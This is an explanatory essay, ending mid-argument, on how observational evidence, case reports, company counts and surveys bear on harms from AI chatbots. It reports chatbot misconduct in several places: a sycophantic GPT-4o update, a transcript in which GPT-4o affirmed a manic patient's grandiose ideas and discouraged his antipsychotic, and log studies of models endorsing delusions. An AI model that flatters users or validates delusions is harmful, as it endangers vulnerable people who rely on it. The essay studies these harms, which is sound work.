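# When observational evidence should justify acting on harms from AI chatbots

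## What has to be decided, and what counts as evidence?

Chatbots hold open-ended conversations with people using large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users, families and clinicians have reported cases in which heavy use left people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, strengthened their delusions or preceded self-harm. Most research on these reports is observational, meaning that researchers record who used a chatbot and how they fared, but don't decide who uses one.

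Suppose a company finds in its own records, or a regulator finds in a survey, that the heaviest users are doing worse than everyone else. Either could respond in several ways, given here roughly in order of how much they take away from users. The mildest is to monitor. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes registries of AI exposure, modelled on the networks that collect reports of side effects from medicines. The next is to warn users. A company can also change a default, for instance by keeping a chatbot's memory of past conversations off unless the user turns it on. A government can restrict access, as New York did in October 2026 with a law that requires chatbots to verify users' ages and limits the features open to under-18s, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026).

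The last step is to withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began rolling back a GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too eager to please. But not every withdrawal is a safety measure. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it cited low usage, with 0.1 percent of users choosing the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

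The finding about heavy users is, on its own, weak evidence of what the chatbot did. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a large survey, notes that its results fit depression leading to AI use as well as they fit AI use leading to depression. For adolescents, the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a literature made up mostly of one-off surveys, case reports and self-reported data. How much certainty each step requires is a separate problem, though a warning requires less than a ban. Whether the finding justifies any of these steps depends first on what it means for a chatbot to cause harm.

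### Three concerns, one causal chain

Sycophancy, dependence and self-harm often appear together in discussions of chatbots, and they are different kinds of thing.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Because it is a property of the model, a company can measure it with test conversations before anyone has come to harm. The standard example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. This is good evidence about the model but not yet evidence about any user's health.

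Emotional dependence is a felt need for a chatbot, with distress at separation or loss of control over use. It is bad in itself for many of the people who have it, and it may also lead to other harms, such as dropping one's friends. Epidemiologists call a variable a mediator if the exposure (the suspected cause of harm, here chatbot use) causes it and it causes a later outcome. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, distinguish the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, from the direct effect, which does not.

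If sycophancy leads to self-harm only through months of growing dependence, a limit on daily use might prevent it. If a sycophantic model can also lead to self-harm by endorsing a despairing thought in a user's first conversation, the limit would not prevent that. Igelström and colleagues warn that separating the direct effect from the effect through dependence requires assumptions that researchers can rarely verify.

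Self-harm is the last step in the chain, and its most serious forms are rare as well as grave. When a harm is rare, it matters a great deal whether its risk is reported as a ratio or a difference. Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), imagine an exposure that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million. The risk ratio is 3, which sounds alarming, but the risk difference is 0.000002, which sounds negligible. Across 100 million users, that difference would mean 200 additional cases. A regulator would have to weigh that number, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

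### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a lonely fifteen-year-old uses a companion app every day and is depressed a year later. The app's causal effect is the difference between the year she had and the year she would have had if everything up to the start had been the same but she had never opened the app. According to *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill declined to define causation but had the same comparison in mind. His decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the bad outcome occurred.

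Nobody can observe the second year. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) describes four kinds of people: those who develop the outcome with or without the exposure, those who develop it only with the exposure, those who develop it only without the exposure, and those who never develop it. The teenager used the app and became depressed, which rules out the last two. Either she would have become depressed anyway or she became depressed because of the app, and we can't tell which from her history alone. The app and the loneliness could both be causes, so asking which was "the" cause doesn't help. Suzuki points out that most outcomes need several conditions at once, and that removing any one of them blocks that particular route to the outcome.

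So researchers turn to averages. Write Y¹ for a person's outcome with the exposure and Y⁰ for the outcome without it, with 1 for depressed and 0 for not. The average causal effect is then

Pr(Y¹ = 1) − Pr(Y⁰ = 1),

the share of a population who would become depressed if everyone used the app, minus the share if nobody did.

A treatment can have no effect on average and still harm some people. Hernán and Robins give an invented example of twenty people who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone got one and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Similarly, if a chatbot comforts some lonely teenagers and isolates others, a study could correctly find no effect on average even though the chatbot harmed the second group.

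### Why users and non-users differ

A study can compare teenagers who use the app with teenagers who do not, but it cannot observe how either group would have fared in the other condition. For several reasons, the difference between the two groups may not equal the effect of the app.

Loneliness may have led the teenager to the app and also made her depressed. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. Or she may have started using the app because she was already becoming depressed, which is reverse causation. In both cases, heavy users would be more depressed than other teenagers even if the app had no effect.

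Suzuki uses invented figures to show how far this can distort a result. Suppose the exposure is daily use of a companion app and the outcome is depression. Among users, 39 percent become depressed, compared with 30 percent of non-users, a gap of nine points. But although no real study could observe this, 34 percent of the users would have become depressed without the app. The app therefore accounts for five of the nine points, and the other four come from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Non-users are more sensitive to the app, and using it would have raised their rate from 30 percent to 45. The study reports only the nine-point gap, but a regulator deciding whether to take the app away from its present users needs the five-point effect, and one deciding whether to let it spread to new users needs the fifteen-point effect.

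Selection is a subtler problem, which arises when exposure and outcome both affect who ends up in the data. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later, when only 439 (37.1 percent) responded. Suppose that unhappy users stayed in the study if they were attached to the app and dropped out if they were not. Those who remained would then show a link between attachment and unhappiness that was absent from the original group. The researchers rightly applied a statistical correction for uneven dropout, but its reliability depends on how accurately it models who returns. The study also included only people who were users at the start. Of those who returned, 108 had since stopped using chatbots, but they are not equivalent to people who never started.

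The remaining problem is chance, which a bigger sample mostly deals with when outcomes are common but may not when they are rare. If the risk is again one in a million for non-users and three in a million for users, a study following 100,000 of each, far more than most studies of chatbots could recruit, would record an average of 0.4 cases in total. About two times in three it would record none, and a careless reader would take that as reassurance about an exposure that triples the risk.

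Randomisation deals with both confounding and reverse causation. If a coin flip decides whether the teenager gets the app, neither her loneliness nor a depression that has already begun can influence the assignment. Lonely and depressed teenagers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do teenagers with any other trait, including traits nobody measured. Under the same conditions, the two groups would then have had the same outcomes on average, which epidemiologists call exchangeability. The group without the app can therefore be used to estimate how the group with it would have fared that year without it.

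Chance differences between the groups remain, though they shrink as the trial grows. Selection can also return after random assignment if people drop out. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists dropout among the main weaknesses of long chatbot trials, along with the possibility that people talk differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

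### An exposure that will not hold still

Hernán and Robins remark that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until someone specifies the comparison, for example 150 mg by mouth every day for five years against no aspirin. This is easy to do for a pill but seriously difficult for a chatbot, because "daily use" is not a single treatment that people either receive or don't.

A chatbot's replies depend on the user. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a rude chatbot. A therapist soon steers the conversation back to civility, while an internet troll responds with an insult and the conversation escalates. Both were assigned to the rude chatbot, but only the troll's conversation stayed rude, and the trait that caused this difference may also affect the outcome. Random assignment therefore reveals the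 effect of being assigned to a chatbot with certain settings, but estimating the effect of the conversation that followed requires further assumptions. This is less of a problem for a regulator than it might seem, because companies choose the settings and rules can change them. It is a bigger problem when someone wants to know which feature of the conversations caused the harm.

Memory makes the problem grow over time. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that a person at interaction 500 faces a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, and that the person has partly shaped it. After hundreds of exchanges, two participants in the same arm of a trial may no longer have equivalent chatbots. Parikh and colleagues class this under what epidemiologists call multiple versions of treatment. A study can still estimate an effect, but the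 result is an average over all the versions, and its usefulness depends on how much they differ. Nobody has shown that the differences are small for chatbots.

The model also changes, often without the user's knowledge. The sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o was on general release for only days. In March 2026 an update called GPT-5.3 Instant altered ChatGPT's tone and conversational flow, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Eight days later the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A study that questioned ChatGPT users in early 2025 and again a year later would have covered several models under the name ChatGPT, and by the time it appeared, users might no longer be able to choose the model it described. Findings about chatbots therefore need to specify the model and the date.

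What people use chatbots for also matters. Nagata and Tsuchiya (2026), in a letter to an epidemiology journal, observe that young people's uses range from help with learning to emotional expression and everyday conversation. A teenager who checks her algebra with a chatbot every evening and one who talks to a simulated boyfriend every evening both count as daily users. A study that records only frequency would group them together and could miss a real effect of simulated romance. Parikh and colleagues would have studies record five things about each person: access, which systems they use, how intensively, for what purpose, and how far they depend on them. A survey could feasibly collect most of this.

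Company logs contain the exact times and text of conversations, but companies hold most of this material privately, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Even with full access, researchers could only compare some users with others, such as heavy users with light ones or users of one model with users of another. They could not learn from the logs how any of these people would have fared with no chatbot, because the logs include only people who used one. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette purchasers alone.

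Surveys do reach non-users, but non-users tend to have less education than users. In the nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73 percent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education is also associated with health, so a simple comparison of users with non-users reintroduces confounding.

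### Who counts as unexposed?

Chatbots may affect even people who never use them. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between the ambient level in a city's air and the personal dose that one resident breathes in. Personal AI exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as the teenager's evenings with her companion app. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions, feeds and other people, whether or not they choose it. If the teenager stops seeing her best friend because the app has taken the friend's place, the app has affected the friend, who never installed it. A study that counted the friend as unexposed would understate the harm.

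The two kinds of exposure call for different remedies and different studies. Parikh and colleagues match ambient exposure with regulation, and with research that compares whole populations before and after a change. They match personal exposure with education and behaviour change, and with studies that follow individuals. Dependence and self-harm after heavy use are mainly harms of personal exposure. The pollution analogy should not be taken much further, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge, because a chatbot, unlike soot, may help people at moderate levels of use and harm them at extreme ones.

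Trials have a version of this problem too, because participants in every arm can open another chatbot at home. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, checked for this by repeating its analyses while adjusting for how often each participant usually used AI. Four of the 71 terms in its statistical models crossed a significance threshold, but none of the effects of the assigned conditions crossed the conventional 5 percent threshold in either direction. Outside use need not ruin a trial, but researchers have to measure it.

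Parikh and colleagues also sketch a properly specified question. The study would include adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression, and measure their chatbot use over twelve months through self-reports and phone app logs. It would count new depressive episodes, identified by a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for adolescents or by a clinical diagnosis. It would adjust for mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. They list the same difficulties for this design as those above, and add that chatbot use takes time from other activities, so the harm may come from lost sleep or missed football practice.

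Such a study would estimate how sustained use affects teenagers like the one in the example. It would not estimate the effect of a warning label, since a label affects only those who heed it, or the effect of withdrawing one model, since many of its users would quickly switch to another.

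## What can case reports and usage counts show?

The first warnings about chatbots came from psychiatrists' notes, from users and their relatives, and from OpenAI's counts of its own users' conversations. Drug-safety agencies would call these safety signals, meaning information that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation but does not yet establish the harm. These agencies have worked with such signals for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to chatbots.

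### Notes, forms and patients

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients seen by one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings supplied by ChatGPT (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*), and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that those of 38 patients fitted a potentially harmful effect. Of these patients, eleven had worsened delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, five had eating disorders, and the rest had various other conditions. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

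Neither 38 out of 54,000 (0.07 percent) nor 38 out of 126 (30 percent) is a rate of harm, though the first could be used to play the problem down and the second to play it up. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the notes omit many users, and staff were much more likely to write a note when a patient brought a chatbot into a delusion than when a patient used one for something ordinary, such as finding recipes. The raters also counted cases in which the chatbot was only the object of a delusion, and some of those patients might otherwise have had a similar delusion about something else.

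Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that many more went unrecorded. But the unrecorded cases are patients who got worse while using a chatbot, and nobody knows how many of them got worse because of it. Østergaard still thinks the evidence is good enough to urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. That is a modest step, though some of the 32 patients who used chatbots constructively would lose something by it.

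*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts from people who already linked a chatbot to some harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After the researchers removed duplicates and accounts with too little detail, 185 remained, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. ChatGPT featured in 68 percent of the accounts, which may only reflect its market share.

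The raters agreed only moderately about who was deluded, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The form may also have shaped the answers, because it asked relatives directly whether the person had called the AI conscious and whether the person had withdrawn from others. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme, and isolation was the item on which users' and relatives' accounts differed most, by 54 percentage points. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection and say they provide no evidence of prevalence or causality. That is the right reading, since people joined the sample in order to report harm.

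*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, includes counts from two clinicians. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in one year and thought that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two. A psychologist in Nashville reported seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Both counts include only chatbot users with delusions. Finding out whether chatbot users are more likely than non-users to become deluded would also require the number of users without delusions and the numbers of non-users with and without them.

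Adding the tallies together does not help much, partly because the same patient could appear in a newspaper, on a support group's form and in a medical journal. What counts as a case also varies. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review built on numbered cases, lists an expert commentary as case 21 and another literature review as case 22.

### What OpenAI counted

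Unlike the clinicians, OpenAI has a denominator, the total number of active users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a typical week about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these rates by 800 million weekly users to get 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

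Measurement error alone makes these numbers unreliable. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate. In an invented example, 200 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. The system catches 180 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 500 people. It therefore flags 680 users, roughly 0.07 percent, when the true share is 0.02 percent. An estimate can also be too low, because a system may miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly. OpenAI did not publish the rate of either error for its estimates, and it warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

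Even if the figures are exactly right, they measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many became distressed because of it. People in crisis have always looked for someone to talk to, and many will turn to a free service that is available in the middle of the night. To tell whether ChatGPT caused the distress, researchers would need to measure the same signs in the same way among similar people who don't use it, and the company's logs don't include those people.

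Outside statistics can't easily fill the gap either. According to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group that Platformer cites, 12.6 percent of 18-to-25-year-olds in the United States seriously considered suicide during 2024. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.15 percent of users who show signs of suicidal planning, because it covers a year and the 0.15 percent covers a week. The yearly share of users would also be 0.15 percent if the same users showed these signs every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8 percent, if different users did each week. The two figures also cover different ages and countries, and the yearly figure measures suicidal thoughts while the weekly one measures what users type.

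Newer company figures measure use rather than distress. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news story relaying Reuters, covers OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours without a break. The second figure matters more here, because the harms at issue mostly follow heavy use. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes, and it took this as a sign that its measures work. But some of those users might have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random half of long sessions.

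### The deaths to expect anyway

With deaths, the missing comparison matters most. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If 800 million users died at that rate, and chatbots had no effect on any of them, the number of deaths in a year would be

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000.

That is nearly 1,400 a week. Almost all of these people would have used ChatGPT within days of their deaths, because the group includes only weekly users. Some would have talked to it about suicide. Even if chatbots were harmless, journalists and lawyers could therefore regularly find deaths that followed conversations with one. Families have sued over several such deaths.

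This estimate is crude because suicide rates differ several-fold between countries and vary with age and sex, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. A better estimate would apply the rate for each age, sex and country to the number of users in that group, which only the company knows. It would also account for users' mental health. If unhappy people are more likely to use chatbots, more than 72,000 deaths would occur among users even if chatbots had no effect. The 800 million users also change every week as people join and leave.

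ChatGPT could still affect its users' suicide risk. If it raised or lowered that risk by 5 percent, about 3,600 more or fewer of them would die each year, which would be a very large effect. But the yearly total would be 75,600 or 68,400, and both are well within the uncertainty about the starting rate. News coverage would also look much the same in either case. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide rarely make the news, so we can't tell from reports of individual tragedies even whether the net effect is good or bad.

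### How drug agencies read reports

Medicines regulators have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects, but analysts cannot tell from them how many people took each drug without incident. They therefore compare the reports with one another. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 18.6 million patient reports to find which drugs appeared unusually often alongside bone disorders. This method, called disproportionality analysis, begins with a two-by-two table like the one below, which uses an imaginary registry of complaints about chatbots.

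| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app A | 30 | 170 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 1,900 |

Among reports about app A, the odds of a delusion are 30 to 170. Among reports about other chatbots they are 100 to 1,900. The reporting odds ratio divides the first by the second:

(30 ÷ 170) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,900) ≈ 3.35.

The 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 2.2 to 5.2. Liu and colleagues required a ratio of at least 3 with a lower bound above 1, so app A would pass that test. They also required three other statistics to agree, two of which pull extreme results from small numbers back towards no effect.

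The table doesn't count users, so the ratio would be the same whether app A had a million users or a hundred million. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to delusions. If the developer fixed a billing fault and 100 of the other complaints about app A disappeared, the ratio would rise to about 8.1.

Press coverage distorts the ratio in a more worrying way. Suppose a newspaper story about app A and delusions prompts readers who had kept quiet to come forward, doubling the reports from 30 to 60. The ratio also doubles, to 6.7, although the app is as safe as before. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting. It is a serious possibility for the Human Line Project's accounts, since the form opened in August 2025, when chatbot delusions were already in the news.

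Under-reporting can hide a signal. If people sent in only a tenth of the reports of every kind, the counts in the table would be 3, 17, 10 and 190. The ratio would still be 3.35, but the interval would run from 0.8 to 13, which includes 1, so there would no longer be a signal. In practice, people do not under-report evenly. Someone who has lost insight into a delusion won't report it, and someone ashamed of an attachment to a companion app may not either. The registry would also raise no alarm if every chatbot on the market caused delusions at the same rate, because the ratio for each would be near 1.

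Liu and colleagues found 7,284 reports for alendronic acid, with a reporting odds ratio of 22.7. The interval is narrow, from 22.1 to 23.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But alendronic acid treats osteoporosis, which is one of the disorders they counted, so much of the signal probably reflects the illness for which doctors prescribe the drug. Liu and colleagues list this problem, indication bias, among the method's weaknesses. A companion app that attracts lonely people could produce an equally strong signal for loneliness in the same way.

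For chatbots, even this imperfect monitoring hardly exists. An article in Psychiatric Times (October 2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. The Human Line Project's form is the nearest thing to a registry among these sources, but it accepts only accounts of harm. It also provides little basis for comparing products, since only 15 of the 185 accounts involved Character.AI, compared with 126 for ChatGPT.

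### When a few cases are enough

Doctors are sometimes right to act on a handful of cases, and thalidomide is the classic example. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In late 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, independently linked it to babies born with missing or severely shortened limbs. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany that November. By then it had injured about 10,000 children worldwide.

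Nobody had run a trial, and the cases carried weight mainly because the outcome was so rare. Suppose a limb defect occurs in one birth in 100,000, and an obstetrician sees three among 20 births to women who took the same tablet. Chance would produce that in about one in a trillion groups of 20 births. The obstetrician can compare these births with all the others that doctors have attended, which are so numerous and so rarely involve the defect that no one needs to record them as a formal comparison group.

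The timing of doses was also evidence that thalidomide caused the birth defects. The drug damaged limbs only when the mother took it during the few weeks of early pregnancy when limbs form. Differences between women who took sedatives and women who didn't could not easily explain that pattern.

When a reaction is reversible, doctors can also stop the drug and see whether the patient improves (dechallenge). Sometimes they or the patient then restart it and see whether the reaction returns (rechallenge). If a rash twice fades when a patient stops her tablets and returns when she restarts them, that is strong evidence that the tablets cause it, because she serves as her own comparison. The test only works if the condition is stable enough not to come and go by itself and nothing else changes at the same time. Thalidomide's injuries were permanent, but a similar pattern appeared across whole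 countries, where affected births dropped off several months after sales stopped.

Evidence from stopping and resuming use is only as reliable as the record of what else changed. Liu and colleagues had this kind of evidence in their drug reports but left it out of their causal assessment because spontaneous reports are too unreliable for that purpose. A careful clinician who follows one patient for months can keep a more reliable record.

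### Chatbot cases put to the same tests

Serious thoughts of suicide are too common among young adults for a few cases to be good evidence that chatbots cause them. At the rate Platformer quotes, there is about a 47 percent chance that three or more of 20 Americans aged 18 to 25 would have such thoughts in a given year. A therapist who noticed three such patients among 20 young chatbot users would therefore have learned almost nothing about chatbots.

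Delusions are not as rare as the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and a delusion about something new is not in itself evidence of a new illness. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral* that patients had delusions about radio, television, satellites and the internet as each arrived. They hypothesize that chatbots differ because they answer back and help to build the belief. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description and not an established diagnosis.

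One published case comes closer to the thalidomide pattern. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) mentions in passing a patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Psychosis has many causes, but bromide poisoning comes only from bromide, which hardly anyone takes now. If the conversation did contain the suggestion, the causal chain would be short and fairly convincing. But the harm would have come from bad medical advice, so the case would not bear on whether long, flattering conversations derange people.

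Timing is weak evidence of harm from a product that people use every day, because any illness a daily user develops will begin within a day of use. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. Reported harms clustered in the second and third quarters of 2025, soon after OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory across chats. This is suggestive, but only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a date of onset, people recalled those dates afterwards, and a form that opens in August will tend to collect reports of harms from the preceding months. Morrin and colleagues also acknowledge that chatbot use was growing.

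The most interesting cases involve patients who stopped or resumed using a chatbot. Shah and Morrin's patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o, which encouraged his belief in a spiritual awakening. The hospital detained him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over the next two weeks. But he had also stopped taking drugs, begun the antipsychotic olanzapine, started sleeping and seen a psychologist, and any of these could explain his improvement. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

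Augustin and colleagues describe the other case as the first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI. The patient, a medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD, came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. She recovered, then fell ill again after going back to the chatbot. This resembles a positive rechallenge, in which a harm returns when exposure resumes, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, which can cause a relapse by itself. The case is stronger evidence of causation than timing alone, but much weaker than a rash that returns when a patient resumes a drug.

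Even if a patient's symptoms improved after they stopped using a chatbot and returned after they resumed, the sequence would need careful interpretation. A person who is recovering may lose interest in the chatbot and stop because they are already improving. The test has to be read differently for emotional dependence, since distress on stopping is part of the condition and a dependent user should feel worse at first. The test is impossible for suicide. Doctors also could not ethically ask a patient to resume using a chatbot to see whether delusions return, so relapses will mostly come from patients who resume by choice, often while other things in their lives are changing too.

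### What the logs add

Chatbot case reports can document exposure better than drug case reports can. A chat log records the conversation word for word and in order, whereas a drug report may not even establish that the patient took the drug.

Shah and Morrin's patient gave them a transcript. It begins after the drug-taking, so the chatbot, GPT-4o, cannot have started the chain of events, though it could have made matters worse. It told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his grandiose ideas, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine. We don't need a comparison group to establish that it gave a manic man this advice.

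The log supports the claim that the chatbot's advice changed what he did, which is narrower than the claim that the chatbot caused his psychosis. He refused olanzapine in the emergency department and named the chatbot's advice as an influence, which is about as direct as evidence from a single case gets. Still, he accepted the drug once admitted and then refused it again during a later hospital stay, after his carers had restricted his chatbot use, so he may have been inclined to refuse it anyway. The transcript is also incomplete, and Shah and Morrin note that he could have asked for a more supportive style in another chat that they never saw.

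Augustin and colleagues summarise an analysis by Jared Moore and colleagues of a larger set of logs, containing 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, and delusional content in more than 45 percent of all messages. When a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to continue. These figures describe such conversations, but we cannot tell whether 70 percent is unusual without logs from similar people who stayed well. A user whose conviction is already growing may also draw out more agreement and keep talking for longer, so the chatbot's endorsement may not be what prolongs the conversation.

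Researchers can also use chat logs to replay the exposure, which no drug report allows. After recovering, Shah and Morrin's patient gave the same prompt to a different language model, and it suggested that he see a doctor. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran a similar test on a large scale, with more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of the relevant conversations, compared with roughly 2 to 36 percent for the newest models. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these figures are not rates for the public.

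Replaying a conversation with another model can show what that model would have told the patient, but not whether he would have listened, slept or taken his medicine. Replays also show that case reports can become outdated as models change. Transluce could reach the older models only through the interface for software developers, and they may have behaved differently in the apps that patients used. Even so, the older and newer models differed enough that a case from the spring of 2025 may be informative about GPT-4o but quite misleading about the model the same person would open today.

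## Does frequent chatbot use cause depression, or follow from it?

Case reports and OpenAI's counts leave out people who don't use chatbots, but surveys of the general public include them. The largest one on depression, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, appeared in January 2026. Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and seven colleagues surveyed 20,847 adults between 20 April and 27 May 2025. Respondents reported how often they used AI of any kind and filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate depression.

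Of the people who used AI every day, 32.0 percent reached that score, compared with 25.9 percent of everyone else. After adjusting for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural residence, the researchers found that daily users had 29 percent higher odds of depression (odds ratio 1.29, 95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Applied to the 25.9 percent rate, that odds ratio gives 31.1 percent, or about five more depressed people in every hundred. This is a risk ratio of 1.20, which is lower than the odds ratio because depression was common in this sample.

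People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the questionnaire than non-users (0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). One point out of 27 hardly matters to one person, but five more depressed people in every hundred daily users would be a serious public-health problem if AI were the cause. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, is therefore too quick to dismiss correlations of this size as not worth worrying about.

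Ferguson's better objection is that people with depression tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which could produce a correlation even if they actually used it no more than other people. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist quoted alongside him, considers reverse causation and confounding by factors such as social isolation just as plausible as harm from AI.

The survey narrows these possibilities a little. People who used AI more were no more likely to use social media often, and adjusting for social media left the results unchanged, so the link with depression does not simply reflect time spent online. Personal use of AI was associated with slightly higher depression scores (0.31 points, 0.10 to 0.52), but use for work or school was not. In *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, Lee (2026) suggests that distressed people may be drawn to personal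 use, and predicts that using AI for company will be more strongly linked to depression than using it for practical problems.

*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, gives that prediction little support. How often students used AI had no association with their depressive symptoms. Using it for chat or companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but so was using it for writing (0.060) and programming (0.057). Programming help seems unlikely to make students depressed. A more natural explanation is that coursework pressure leads students to seek such help and also makes them feel worse. Something similar could explain the result for companionship.

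### How lonely would daily users have to be?

The January survey didn't adjust for loneliness. Loneliness could account for the whole result if it were strongly enough related to both AI use and depression, and epidemiologists can calculate how strong those relationships would have to be.

The method goes back to an argument about cigarettes. In the 1950s smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might cause both the smoking and the cancer. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959 that if smoking had no effect, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If only people with the trait got lung cancer, a ratio of nine would be enough to explain the difference in risk. If some people without the trait also got cancer, the ratio would have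 to be even higher. Nobody could name such a trait, which greatly weakened Fisher's objection.

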